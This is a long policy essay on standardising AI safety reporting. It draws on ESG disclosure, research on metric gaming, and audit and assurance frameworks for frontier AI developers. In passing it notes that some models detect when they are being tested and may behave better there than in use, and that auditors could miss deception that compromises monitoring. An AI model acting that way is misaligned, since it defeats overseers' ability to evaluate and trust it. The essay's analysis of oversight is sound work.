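The number of jurisdictions that have adopted the ISSB standards depends on what counts as adoption. In June 2025, the IFRS Foundation (2025) counted 36 that had adopted or otherwise used the standards, or were finalising plans to do so. They represented more than 60% of the world's economic output, but only 14 had taken binding decisions to adopt both S1 and S2, as IPE reported.

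By February 26, 2026, the foundation's list had grown to 43 jurisdictions, with the EU counted once. Twelve had an effective date in the 2025 reporting year or earlier. Fourteen, including Canada, China, Japan and the UK, had no settled date. S&P Global used narrower categories and found that, as of July 22, 35 jurisdictions had adopted the standards for voluntary or compulsory use and another 11 planned to.

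National versions also differ. Australia removed references to industry-specific climate metrics. Jordan made the climate requirements compulsory from 2026 and left the rest of S1 optional. In the UK, listed companies will have to report direct emissions from 2028, value chain emissions from 2029 and other sustainability matters from 2030, or explain why they haven't. Such changes help companies prepare, but they mean that two reports following ISSB-based rules may cover different things.

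Some governments have weakened their reporting requirements. Brazil was among the first to adopt the standards, but in June 2026 its securities regulator replaced compulsory reporting with a rule that companies must either report or explain why they have not. South Korea expanded its planned requirement in July, deciding that reporting from 2028 would cover listed companies with assets of at least 10 trillion won, a third of the previous threshold. It did so because conflict in the Middle East had raised energy prices and made climate and energy risks more pressing.

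The EU has reduced how many companies must report and how much they must disclose. Under a directive in force since March 18, 2026, only companies with more than 1,000 employees and more than €450 million in turnover must report. The European Parliament's *Certain corporate sustainability reporting and due diligence requirements (Omnibus I)* (2026) adds that companies that had to report for 2024 but are now below the threshold need not report for 2025 or 2026.

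The revised ESRS have over 60% fewer compulsory data points, according to the European Commission's *Commission adopts revised sustainability reporting standards* (2026). The Commission expects reporting costs to fall by more than 30% per company. The standards took effect on November 10, 2026, and apply to financial years from January 2027, according to XBRL's *Revised ESRS become law*. A shorter list may make the remaining reports easier to compare, because companies have fewer items to interpret in their own way, but readers can no longer compare them with companies that stop reporting.

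The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted climate disclosure rules in March 2024. Lawsuits kept them from taking effect, and in 2025 the SEC said it would stop defending them in court. On May 29, 2026, the SEC (2026) proposed rescinding the rules, which it called "overly burdensome and costly". The public could comment until August 3, after which the SEC would decide whether to rescind them, according to Debevoise's *SEC Proposes to Rescind Climate Disclosure Rules* (2026).

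Chemnick (2026), in *Public pension managers urge SEC against scrapping climate disclosures*, reports that public pension fund managers asked the SEC to keep its climate disclosure rules, saying that the information isn't always available otherwise. Investor demand helped create the global standards, but it was not enough to bring the American rules into force.

California has gone further than the federal government. Many large companies that do business there must report Scope 1 and Scope 2 emissions from November 10, 2026, and Scope 3 emissions from 2027. A court injunction has paused a separate California law on reporting climate-related financial risks.

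### What reporting rules have changed

Christensen and colleagues' study of compulsory disclosure left open whether it matters that companies disclose the same things. Cheng and colleagues tested this, using American companies from 2006 to 2020. They took 122 items that a company might disclose, such as water consumption or a policy against child labour, and recorded which ones each company reported. They then compared each company with others in its industry:

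```
similarity = items both companies report / items at least one reports
divergence = 1 − average similarity to the company's industry peers
```

If one company reports 40 items and a competitor reports 30, with 20 in common, they report 50 different items between them, so their similarity is 20/50, or 0.4. Pairs of companies that used the same reporting framework had more similar reports than other pairs, which suggests that the frameworks make reports more alike.

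Cheng and colleagues found that raters disagreed more about companies whose reports were unlike their competitors', even after controlling for how much each company disclosed. The link was weak, with a one standard deviation increase in reporting divergence associated with only a 4.5% of a standard deviation increase in rating disagreement, about enough to move a company from the 50th percentile of disagreement to the 52nd. The study may understate the link because it recorded only whether a company reported an item, not how the company measured it.

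The apparent effect on investors was larger. When reporting divergence was one standard deviation above average, ESG funds' holdings responded a third less to a company's ratings. The ratings were also 24% less informative about the company's ESG performance the following year, as measured by news coverage. Cheng and colleagues found in an earlier draft that share prices reacted less to bad ESG news about companies with unusual reports, possibly because investors had trouble telling how bad the news was.

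These are associations, so something else about unusual companies could explain them. The best evidence of causation comes from an EU reporting law that also affected American industries in which many companies have European subsidiaries. After the law passed, reports in those industries became more alike than reports in other American industries, and raters disagreed less about their environmental performance. The change came from environmental reporting, which has more standard quantities than social reporting. The affected industries may also have been responding to pressure from European customers, so the comparison does not completely isolate the law's effect.

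These results are compatible with those of Christensen and colleagues. Raters can disagree more when companies publish more information, even though having companies publish the same items can reduce disagreement. A law that asks AI developers to describe their approach in their own words may therefore increase disclosure without increasing agreement among raters, while a common list of items is more likely to increase both.

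Some reporting rules also seem to have reduced emissions. *The impact of carbon disclosure mandates on emissions and financial operating performance* (Downar, Ernstberger and colleagues, 2021) examines a 2013 rule that made listed British companies disclose their greenhouse gas emissions. These companies cut their emissions by about 8% relative to similar companies elsewhere in Europe, with no significant change in gross margins. The researchers could measure emissions before and after the rule because plants in the EU's carbon market already had to report them.

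In *Greenhouse Gas Disclosure and Emissions Benchmarking* (2023), Tomar found that emissions at American industrial facilities fell 7.9% after the government began publishing each facility's figures. Tomar attributes much of this to benchmarking, in which managers used the data to compare themselves with their peers. If that is right, comparable figures can change what companies do even if no rater turns them into a grade. But the study covers emissions from companies' own sites, which are the easiest part of greenhouse gas reporting to measure.

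### What AI safety reporting shares and what it lacks

AI safety reporting already has something like the TCFD's four headings, because the state laws and the EU code cover many of the same topics. Developers that operate in both the United States and the EU also have a practical reason to want a single reporting form. Because there are so few frontier developers, a standard could cover most of the industry quickly, but one developer's refusal would leave a much larger gap than one refusal among thousands of listed companies.

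The most obvious condition missing from AI safety reporting is a common unit. A tonne of carbon dioxide causes the same warming whoever emits it, so emissions from a cement works and an airline can be added together. No such equivalence exists between the chance that a model helps someone make a pathogen and the chance that it escapes its developer's control.

AI reporting can still follow the protocol in separating measured figures from estimates. A developer can count outside testers' working days from its own records, just as a company can measure the fuel it burns. Results of dangerous-capability tests are more like Scope 3 figures, because they depend on methods and assumptions that vary between developers. A standard could now require developers to report the countable facts in a fixed form and to accompany each capability result with the details listed in STREAM. Raters could also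 apply Cheng and colleagues' similarity measure to the nine items in the common core to see whether developers' reports were becoming more alike.

A standard would also need a rule on boundaries. One company may train a model, another may adapt it, and a third may sell access to it with its own filters. Without a rule, all three could claim credit for the same outside test while none reported how well the filters worked. One solution, modeled on the protocol's scopes, would be for each company to report separately on what it controls and what it relies on others to do. The company selling access would report the filters as its own work and the original developer's tests as someone else's.

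Investor demand for AI safety information is weaker than it was for climate information, but investors are paying more attention to AI. The ISSB is considering changes to six SASB standards for technology and communications because AI has changed the sector so much. According to S&P Global, a July 2026 staff paper pointed to new rules on data governance and to the sector's need for reliable energy, water and critical minerals. The paper also noted that technology makes up more than a third of the S&P Global 1200, an index of large companies worldwide. Better reporting on these matters would help investors but would give them little information about whether a developer tests its models for catastrophic risks.

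Stronger investor demand would bring money and attention to AI safety reporting, but could narrow the reports to risks that affect a developer's value. The public, who would bear most of the harm, cannot sell shares in protest or refuse to lend. For disclosures about harm to others, legislators therefore have to supply much of the pressure that investors supplied for the ISSB standards.

Speed may be the hardest condition to meet. Companies measured the same quantity throughout the 22 years between the Greenhouse Gas Protocol's first corporate standard and IFRS S2, but a test of a model's hacking ability can become too easy within a year. An AI standard could keep the more durable items fixed, such as who tested a model and for how long, and revise the list of capability tests on a published schedule. Raters could then follow the fixed items over time even when old and new test results were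 no longer comparable.

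## How standard metrics get gamed and what limits it

Fixed items make a metric easier to follow over time, but developers then know in advance what raters will look at. A developer can respond by doing more of the work the metric covers or by gaming, which means raising its score without improving what the score should measure. Researchers have found both responses to ESG ratings, and there is some evidence of each among AI developers.

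### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart described the problem in 1975, after seeing it in monetary policy. According to *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020), central banks in several countries adopted a monetary measure as a target, and in most cases its relationship with inflation then broke down. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave Goodhart's law its popular wording in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

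*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which pushing a measure further does nothing for the real goal, from a strong form, in which it does harm. The paper proves that which form occurs depends on how often the measure and the goal are very far apart.

Suppose developers' true safety ranges from 40 to 60, and every score is within 5 points of the true value. The safest developer scores at least 55, so the top-ranked developer's true safety must be at least 50. But if a score can be 50 points too high, a developer with a true safety of 40 can rank first with a score of 90, and a customer who trusts the ranking may choose the least safe company. Scorecards based on published policies allow such large errors because writing a policy takes much less work than carrying it out.

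### Measured and unmeasured work

Even an accurate score can do harm if it covers only part of the job. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) studied an employer who wants a worker to do several tasks but can measure only some of them. Their main example is paying teachers according to pupils' test scores. Critics of such pay expected teachers to spend more time on the basic skills the tests covered and less on curiosity, creative thinking and writing.

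An AI developer could face the same choice between two safety tasks. Suppose that running standard tests for known dangers raises its score, while searching for dangers that nobody has listed yet does not. Let `m` be the days of staff time it spends each week on the measured task, `u` the days it spends on the unmeasured one, and `a` the reward it gets, through reputation or sales, for each measured day. It then chooses `m` and `u` to make this as large as possible:

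```
a·m − C(m, u)

where the cost is C(m, u) = ½m² + ½u² + ½mu − 15(m + u)
```

The squared terms make each extra day on a task cost more than the one before. The term `½mu` reflects that the tasks compete for the same staff, so doing more of one makes the other more expensive. The last term represents the developer's own reasons to value safety, which would lead it to do some of this work without any reward.

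The developer adds days to each task until the next day would cost as much as it earns:

```
measured task:    m + ½u − 15 = a
unmeasured task:  u + ½m − 15 = 0

so  m = 10 + (4/3)a   and   u = 10 − (2/3)a
```

Suppose also that the public gains 10 from each measured day and 30 from each unmeasured day:

| Reward per measured day | Measured days | Unmeasured days | Public benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
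| 0 | 10 | 10 | 400 |
| 3 | 14 | 8 | 380 |
| 6 | 18 | 6 | 360 |

With a reward of 6, the developer does 80% more of the work that raises its score. Its staff also do more safety work in total, 24 days instead of 20. But the public is worse off, because the developer does four fewer days of the more valuable work.

Holmstrom and Milgrom derive a formula for the best reward, which in this setting is:

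```
best reward = (value of m − value of u × displacement) / (1 + noise)
            = (10 − 30 × ½) / (1 + noise)
```

Displacement is the unmeasured work lost for each extra measured day, here half a day. The result is negative, so any reward for the score does harm. If an unmeasured day were worth only 10, the top line would be 5 and a modest reward would help. The noise term grows with measurement error and with the developer's dislike of risk. If it were 3, the best reward would fall from 5 to 1.25, because a strong reward for a noisy score mostly adds luck to what the developer receives.

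In the most extreme case that Holmstrom and Milgrom consider, workers don't mind how they divide their time, so even a tiny reward for measured work draws all their effort away from unmeasured work. If the unmeasured work is essential, a fixed wage is then better than any bonus. They use this to explain why homeowners seldom offer builders a bonus for finishing on time, since the builders might take less care over details.

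Work on one task may also make the other easier. If standard tests produce tools and data that help developers look for unknown dangers, rewarding testing also leads to more searching. Both effects seem plausible at an AI developer, and nobody has measured which is stronger. Written promises about the unmeasured task are weak. Stelling and colleagues found that most developers scored near zero on commitments to identify previously unknown risks, although the scorecards may not be the cause.

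A rater can't set the reward for a good score the way an employer sets pay. The reward comes from customers, investors and job applicants, and the rater can weaken it only indirectly, for example by publishing ranges instead of exact ranks. The developer has more control over incentives inside the company. Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend giving easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another, so a developer could have a separate team search for unknown dangers and keep that team's pay and budget independent of any scorecard.

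### Five ways to raise a score

**Selective disclosure** means publishing flattering facts and omitting the rest, or avoiding comparison altogether. Wan and colleagues contacted 23 companies for the 2025 transparency index, and only seven submitted reports, down from 14 the year before. One company said its team was too busy, and another said this type of transparency was not appropriate for companies that sell mainly to other businesses. The second excuse is weak because the three top scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses.

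**Box-ticking** satisfies the wording of an indicator without serving its purpose. Berg, Jay and colleagues give the example of a company that has the right proportion of managers from a disadvantaged group but continues to mistreat the group's members. The Future of Life Institute describes a similar problem at Meta, whose whistleblowing policy scored reasonably well even though Meta was enforcing an agreement that stopped a person from criticising the company.

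**Vague wording** makes a promise hard to break. Stelling and colleagues found thresholds that depend on words like "severe" and "acceptable" but have no measurable conditions. Many developers also promise to develop safeguards later instead of specifying them now. Vague promises work best against a scorecard that only checks whether a framework mentions a topic. SaferAI's method gives less credit for loose language, but a developer may still accept a lower score rather than make a promise that could delay a product.

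**Tuning to known tests** raises scores on particular questions more than it improves the underlying ability or behaviour. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a teacher in South Carolina who passed answers to a statewide test to her students in 1989 to improve her own performance rating. An AI developer can do something similar unintentionally if test questions end up in its training data. Wan and colleagues found that no company adequately discloses how much its training data overlaps with its tests. Recent research has found that some models can detect when they are being tested, so good behaviour in a test may not carry over to ordinary use.

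A developer can improve its record by **changing its promises** rather than its conduct. Suppose it has made ten promises and keeps eight, for a score of 80%. If it deletes the two it doesn't keep from its framework, it scores 100%.

Outsiders can seldom prove that a developer did any of this to raise its score. A vague promise may reflect real uncertainty, and a team that says it is busy may be telling the truth. The score is misleading either way, so a rater can correct for the effect without accusing anyone of bad faith.

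### Whether ESG ratings improve conduct

Some companies do behave better after a poor rating. In *How firms respond to being rated*, Chatterji and Toffel (2010) expected companies with poor environmental ratings to respond most, especially if they had cheap ways to improve or more to gain. The rater, KLD, had expanded its coverage, so they could compare newly rated companies with others. *Can Ratings Have Indirect Effects?* (Sharkey and Bromley, 2015) summarises their finding that newly rated companies with poor ratings tended to reduce their emissions more than either unrated companies or companies with better ratings.

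This is fairly strong evidence of real improvement, since companies can't reduce emissions just by rewriting a policy. But many of the available improvements were quick and cheap. In Sharkey and Bromley's examples, an electrical equipment company reduced its copper emissions by lowering the margin of error in cutting wire from 10% to 7%, and a chemicals company had supervisors check for leaks every four hours. Ratings may do less when improvement is expensive, as it would be for an AI developer that had to delay a profitable model.

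Sharkey and Bromley also found that companies often cut emissions when more of their peers were rated, although the relationship varied with the company's own rating and with local competition and regulation. If AI scorecards have a similar effect, they could influence developers they don't cover.

Later studies of ESG ratings are less encouraging. *The economic impact of ESG ratings* (Berg, Heeb and Kölbel, 2024) found that share returns over the year after a downgrade were 2.37% lower than expected, so companies have some reason to care about their ratings. But neither upgrades nor downgrades had a significant effect on capital spending, and companies changed their practices only in governance.

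*ESG Ratings Management* (Cornaggia and Cornaggia, 2024) found signs of gaming in monthly Sustainalytics data from 2009 to 2019. When Sustainalytics gave a criterion more weight, companies' scores on that criterion rose in the same month. A one-percentage-point increase in weight was associated with a rise equal to about 14% of a typical change in score. The effect was strongest for criteria on preparedness, many of which are based on whether a company has a policy on an issue such as money laundering or data privacy.

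Few companies could change their conduct within a month. Cornaggia and Cornaggia also found that the part of the scores linked to the weights did not predict fewer damaging news reports over the next year, and had little power to predict toxic releases over the next two years. They suspect that companies influenced the rater, because Sustainalytics sends each company a draft report and asks for comments. The effect was larger at companies with more ESG-focused investors, which fits this explanation.

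Another possibility is that Sustainalytics changed how it measured a criterion when it changed the weight. That could have moved scores in either direction, but they rose, which makes influence by companies more likely. The researchers did not, however, observe any conversations in which companies might have influenced Sustainalytics.

A company can also improve its rating by moving a problem to another company. Duchin, Gao and Xu (2025), in *Sustainability or Greenwashing*, studied companies that sold polluting factories under environmental pressure. The buyers faced less pressure and often had supply or joint-venture ties with the sellers. Pollution did not fall after the sales, but the sellers received higher ESG ratings. An AI developer could similarly leave a risky application to a partner that no scorecard covers.

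Bams and van der Kroft (2026), in *Tilting the wrong firms?*, give a more hopeful account of ratings that reward promises. They used data on 9,130 companies in 77 countries to score aspirations (reporting, policies, procedures and targets) separately from performance (outcomes and controversies). Ratings from four firms, including MSCI and Sustainalytics, correlated strongly with aspirations but only weakly with performance. Investors who had signed a set of responsible investment principles increased their holdings by 4.54% for each standard deviation of improvement in a company's aspirations, but did not respond to changes in its performance.

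However, companies with higher aspirations tended to improve their performance later, over periods of up to 15 years. They fulfilled plans for green investment about three times as fast as targets for reducing emissions. Bams and van der Kroft argue that this is evidence against greenwashing, in which a company presents itself as more sustainable than it is. They add that companies raised their aspirations and filed more patents for green technology after the investors arrived.

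Both studies could be right, because a policy that a company writes within a month to satisfy a rater may differ from a plan it funds for a decade. The long delay is a serious problem for AI safety, because a rater that waited 15 years to learn which promises were sincere would be judging models that developers had already replaced.

### How AI developers have responded

The transparency index is the clearest evidence that AI companies respond to scorecards. Its first two editions, in October 2023 and May 2024, used the same 100 indicators, and the average score rose from 37 to 58. Every company that appeared in both editions published something new, and companies in the second edition disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators. Several also developed internal processes for reporting.

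The increase is partly due to a change in procedure, which let companies disclose new information in reports they wrote for the index's second edition. The group of companies had also changed. Some of the new information was easy to provide, such as several companies' statements that they did not use human labour to create training data. Still, companies did disclose more, which is what the index measures.

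By 2025 the number of companies willing to submit reports had halved, and six companies that appeared in both the 2024 and 2025 editions of the index scored lower in 2025. The five companies on the 2025 index that belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, all ranked in the middle (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI). Wan and colleagues suggest that major companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low rank but have little to gain from a very high one.

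Other explanations are possible. These companies sell similar products and may have similar reasons for secrecy, and DeepSeek and Alibaba were in the same middle group without belonging to the forum. Positions within the group also changed. Of the six companies in all three editions, Meta and OpenAI were first and second in 2023 and last and second to last in 2025. If Wan and colleagues are right, though, a ranking may mainly help improve the worst performers. A rater who wanted the leaders to do more would have to offer them some benefit for it.

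Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, says its survey is "already having an impact in internal discussions" at the companies, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. He said more than half of the companies took part, after showing little interest at first. This is weak evidence of safer conduct, because Tegmark's institute publishes the index and companies earn credit just for answering the survey.

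Five developers, including Anthropic, Meta and xAI, have also published fuller safety frameworks. The Future of Life Institute observes that they did so as legal deadlines approached in the United States and the EU, so the law may explain these publications better than the scorecards do.

### Weakened promises and the reasons for them

Stelling and colleagues found revisions that made safety commitments less specific or less firm without clear justification. In its summer 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached specified danger levels. Its reviewers wrote that this had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

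Axios notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on AI risk and that several members of its panel share its concerns. A reader might therefore discount the reviewers' opinion of how serious the changes are. But anyone can check the changes by comparing the old and new versions of a published framework.

According to the institute, some developers made their pledges depend on what competitors do. The argument is that if a careful developer stops alone, a less careful one may take the lead, which could leave the public in more danger. In 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and the chief executive of Google DeepMind all expressed support for the option of a pause. But the institute says these proposals would take effect only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, agreed to stop at the same time on terms that others could verify.

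This argument has some force, particularly if the competitor is close behind and has weaker safeguards. But if every developer waits for the others, none of them will stop. The proposals also don't specify what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would decide. Stelling and colleagues raise a related concern that when developers measure risk relative to competitors, one company's lower standard can justify the next company's.

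Conditional pledges are also much harder to score. If a developer promises to pause when its model crosses a threshold, a rater needs to know the test result and whether the developer paused. If the pledge makes an exception for when a competitor is about to reach the same level, the rater also needs to know about the competitor's unreleased models, which are usually secret.

Developers can have good reasons for a revision, such as a test that has become too easy to be useful or a new safeguard that does the job of an old one at lower cost. Stelling and colleagues accept that some discretion may be sensible while the technical questions remain unsettled. They object that without a record of changes and the reasons for them, outsiders can't easily tell whether a developer is adapting its commitments or backing away from them.

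### The cost of changing the questions

A rater can make gaming harder by changing its indicators, but this makes its scores much less comparable over time. Wan and colleagues did this to the transparency index in 2025. They kept only nine of its 100 indicators unchanged, adapted 36 from earlier ones, and wrote 55 new ones.

Wan and colleagues wanted, among other things, to stop rewarding useless disclosures. A company could previously earn a point by describing several of its model's capabilities, however broadly, and they saw no value in learning that a language model was capable of "text generation". Under the new criterion, a company must list the capabilities it specifically worked to improve in the later stages of training. They also added questions about newer practices, such as training on data generated by other AI models.

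These changes probably made the 2025 scores more informative, but they also make the fall in scores harder to interpret. Between 2024 and 2025, Meta lost 29 points, Mistral 37 and Amazon 2. The stricter questions applied to all three, so they can't fully explain why Meta and Mistral fell so much further than Amazon. But some of the new questions may have suited Amazon better, and the totals don't show how much that mattered. The nine unchanged indicators are too few to settle this, because one different answer would move a score based on them by 11 percentage points.

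The Future of Life Institute carried over all 35 indicators from the previous edition of its index so that readers could follow each company's progress. Keeping the same indicators also gave companies six months or more to prepare for most of the questions.

The risk of keeping an indicator fixed depends on how easily a company can satisfy it without doing the work. A developer that wants to report 30 days of outside testing has to give testers 30 days of access, even if it has known about the indicator for years. It can still choose a weak tester, but it can't get full credit by writing a paragraph. By contrast, a developer can draft a policy in an afternoon and train a model on published test questions. Cornaggia and Cornaggia's results support this distinction, since preparedness scores responded most to changes in weight. This is another reason to keep indicators about completed work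 fixed and to revise the tests.

### A stable core with rotating items

A scorecard could combine a fixed core, such as the nine items shared by the state laws and the EU code, with a second part that changes every year. For the second part, the rater could publish a list of 30 possible indicators, choose ten at random after the evidence deadline, and score every developer on those ten.

A developer that had dealt with only ten of the 30 items would expect to pass about three of those chosen. Because it could not know which items would be chosen, it would have to improve more widely to be confident of a good score. The disadvantage is that scores would depend partly on luck. The same developer could easily pass two items one year and five the next without changing anything, so the rotating part is better for comparing developers within a year and the core is better for following them over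 time.

When a core indicator has to change, the rater can score both the old and new versions for one year. Suppose a developer scored 60 on the old version last year, and this year scores 54 on the old version and 40 on the new one. Of the 20-point drop, 6 points come from changes in the developer's disclosure or conduct, and 14 from the stricter question. Scoring both versions takes more work, and the 2025 transparency index already took its team a year, but doing this only for core indicators would keep the extra work manageable.

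If reviewers publish new metric weights as soon as they agree on them, developers can concentrate on the metrics that now count for more, as companies rated by Sustainalytics appear to have done. Reviewers could instead leave a sealed copy of the weights with an outside organisation and publish it after the evidence deadline.

### Unannounced tests and outcome checks

Unannounced tests make it harder for developers to prepare a model for particular questions. Testers could write private questions, open ordinary customer accounts and test the version that people use, without telling the developer when. They could repeat the test after an update to see whether the results last.

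Unannounced tests run through customer access can't cover models that a developer uses only internally. The developer may also find the test questions in its records of customer use, and outsiders can't check questions that remain secret. Testers would therefore need to retire questions regularly and publish the old ones so that others could judge their quality. Even if the developer had no warning, a model might recognise the style of a test and behave unusually well.

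Outcome checks compare scores with information that the developer didn't supply for scoring. Cornaggia and Cornaggia did this with news reports and pollution data. A rater of AI developers could check whether companies whose safeguard scores rise also do better in independent tests of their models, such as Gray Swan's. If scores rise for several editions while test results stay the same, the rater should suspect that the indicators reward paperwork.

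With so few developers, a single comparison of this kind would prove little. It is more useful for testing indicators one at a time, because a rater can drop an indicator that never seems to predict anything. Raters should be slower to drop indicators for rare disasters, since a safeguard against model theft could be essential even if nobody has yet tried to steal a model.

### Scoring a revision against the original promise

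A public change log would list each change to a safety framework, with its date, the old and new wording, and the developer's reason. Without one, raters can still find changes by saving every version of a framework and comparing the texts, but only the developer can explain why it made a change.

The rater could then score the developer's conduct against the promise it originally made, as well as against the current one. This would remove the benefit of deleting promises. The developer that kept eight of its ten promises and deleted the other two would still have a record of eight out of ten. But a rater should not treat every revision as a broken promise:

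| Change | Hypothetical example | Result against the original |
|---|---|---|
| Equal or stronger replacement | A harder hacking test replaces one that has become too easy | Kept |
| New condition | "We will pause" becomes "we will pause if our competitors do" | Weakened |
| Early removal | The developer drops a threshold long before any model approaches it | Withdrawn, with the reason |
| Late removal | The developer drops a threshold after a model has crossed it, and releases the model | Broken |

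The date of a revision matters because a developer that revises a threshold before testing a model doesn't yet know whether the old threshold would have been inconvenient. Outsiders may have trouble establishing when the developer first saw the test results, so the log should also include the dates of the relevant tests.

Holding developers to old promises could also discourage them from making ambitious new ones. A developer that kept both of its two easy promises would have a perfect record, while one that kept eight of ten demanding promises would have a record of 80%. A scorecard should therefore print the number and strength of a developer's promises next to the share kept. It should leave a developer with no framework unscored on promise-keeping, but give it no credit for the strength of its commitments.

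## Checking what developers report

A change log is only reliable if the developer keeps it honestly, and the same is true of most of the evidence raters use. Two developers can both report 30 working days of outside testing on the same form. If one took the figure from its access records and the other counted from the day it signed the testers' contract, their identical answers describe different amounts of testing. Unverified figures also favour whichever developer is less careful or more inclined to exaggerate.

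The Future of Life Institute says that having to assume official reports are truthful is a "significant limitation" of its index. The index also leaves out what companies spend on protecting model weights, because they rarely disclose it. An outside auditor could help with both problems by checking what a developer has published and looking at evidence that the developer can't publish.

### How assurance works

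Assurance is an independent check, to a stated level of confidence, that a report is accurate. An audit of a company's accounts is the best-known kind. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) writes international standards for this work, and the IAASB's *International Standard on Sustainability Assurance (ISSA) 5000 Implementation Guide* (2025) lists five elements that every assurance engagement needs. Here they are applied to a developer's claim that outsiders tested all its models before release:

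| Element | In this example |
|---|---|
| Three parties | The developer, the readers of its report and an independent practitioner |
| Subject matter | The tests that took place |
| Suitable criteria | Definitions of "outsider", "test" and "release" |
| Evidence | Contracts, access logs, dated results and interviews with the testers |
| Written report | The practitioner's conclusion and how confident it is |

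An auditor cannot check a promise to test models "as appropriate" because it sets no definite criteria. Precise indicators therefore help auditors as well as raters.

Assurance also requires scepticism. In one of the guide's examples, a food company says its emissions fell because a lockdown cut production. But people might have bought more of its tinned and dry food during a lockdown, so the practitioners check its sales records and find that sales rose. They then ask for an explanation and, if necessary, stock records. Similarly, if a model's test results suddenly improved, an auditor could ask whether the test had changed.

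An auditor's favourable conclusion means that the report is accurate, not that the developer is safe. An auditor could truthfully confirm that a developer gave outside testers only two days with a model, or that it had kept every promise in a very weak framework.

### Limited and reasonable assurance

Practitioners offer two levels of assurance. For reasonable assurance, the level of a normal financial audit, they gather enough evidence to give an opinion that the report is accurate in all important respects. For limited assurance, they do less work and state only that they found nothing to make them believe the report is materially wrong.

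Suppose a developer says outsiders tested all 20 of its models, but the claim is false for two of them. An auditor who checks five models at random will miss the problem if both are among the 15 left unchecked. An auditor who checks 15 will miss it only if both are among the remaining five:

```
5 models checked:   chance of missing both = (15/20) × (14/19) = 0.55
15 models checked:  chance of missing both = (5/20) × (4/19)   = 0.05
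```

The chance of finding at least one false claim rises from 45% to 95%. An auditor who finds one must investigate further, even when giving only limited assurance.

The standards don't set percentages like these. According to the IAASB, limited assurance can be anything from just above a clearly useful minimum to just below reasonable assurance. Two developers could both advertise "limited assurance" after checks of very different depth, so a rater would need to know what the auditor did as well as the label.

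### What ISSA 5000 adds

ISSA 5000 is the IAASB's first standard for checking sustainability reports as a whole. It applies to periods beginning on or after December 15, 2026, according to the audit website ciferi. The IAASB's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) explains that practitioners can use it with any suitable reporting framework and need not be accountants. But they must follow an international ethics code, including its rules on independence, and work for a firm with a quality control system. A firm may follow other rules only if an appropriate authority, such as a regulator, has judged them at least as demanding.

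Practitioners must also consider what a company has left out. The guide describes a mining company that reports on its contribution to some of the United Nations' development goals but omits the goal on marine life. A practitioner who didn't know that mining can contaminate water might not question the omission. Similarly, an AI developer could report accurately on three models and say nothing about a more dangerous fourth.

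ISSA 5000, a standard for sustainability reports, applies when a company has measured something and a practitioner checks the result. Even if it covered AI safety, it would not fit the work of outside testers who run their own tests on a model, because they do the measuring themselves. The IAASB's older general standard, ISAE 3000, covers reports on subjects other than sustainability and past finances.

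Sustainability assurance is also weaker than its standards allow. Most jurisdictions that require it, or plan to, are starting with limited assurance and intend to move to reasonable assurance later. The EU dropped its planned move to reasonable assurance in February 2026, according to ciferi.

### Four levels for AI developers

The most detailed proposal for auditing AI developers comes from Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*. The lead author, Miles Brundage, directs the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI). The proposal is for auditors to use confidential information to verify developers' claims and to judge their practices against relevant standards. It defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs):

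| Level | Time and estimated cost | Access | Could detect | Could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Several versions of a model, with safeguards on or off; a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Abilities that are hard to draw out; any deliberate concealment |
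| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Some of the model's internals; samples of training records; staff interviews | Careless practices; selective reporting of test results | Problems in areas the auditor didn't sample; secret training runs |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models, relevant staff and decisions, with continuous monitoring | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
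| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks and unannounced inspections by several teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion |

At AAL-1, an auditor might conclude that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that a model could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At AAL-2, the auditor might say that it repeated the developer's tests and confirmed that the developer followed its release procedure. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. They acknowledge that AAL-1 wouldn't count as an audit in some other industries, because the auditor relies so heavily on the company's word.

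The main argument for auditing whole companies is that an accurate finding about one model can mislead. A developer may control its best-known model well but give its own staff a riskier one. It may loosen a filter after the audit, or protect its public service well but leave its model weights easy to steal. Auditors should therefore state the assumptions behind their conclusions, and a conclusion should lapse when its assumptions no longer hold.

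Neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 was feasible when Brundage and colleagues wrote, so what these levels could detect is a design goal. They thought AAL-3 might be ready by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027 if large investments began soon. Several of the paper's many co-authors work for organisations that evaluate models, such as METR and Apollo Research, and could gain work from a system of audits. The paper's cost estimates, described there as very uncertain, suggest that money is not the main obstacle to the lower levels. For a developer with revenue of $500 million, a $1 million audit would cost 0.2% of revenue.

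### Audits in 2025 and 2026

Brundage and colleagues reviewed the field as of December 2025 and concluded that no auditing yet met their full definition. Most evaluators had the same access as ordinary customers. They usually worked under confidential contracts and assessed one model at one point in time, and developers often updated their systems without asking for another assessment. Some model cards didn't name the evaluators.

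A few checks went further. METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models, and Brundage and colleagues count that review among the first AAL-1 audits. Outside reviewers also examined the safety work behind OpenAI's release of its gpt-oss models. These reviews could challenge a developer's reasoning, but auditors at AAL-1 can't rule out that the developer withheld information.

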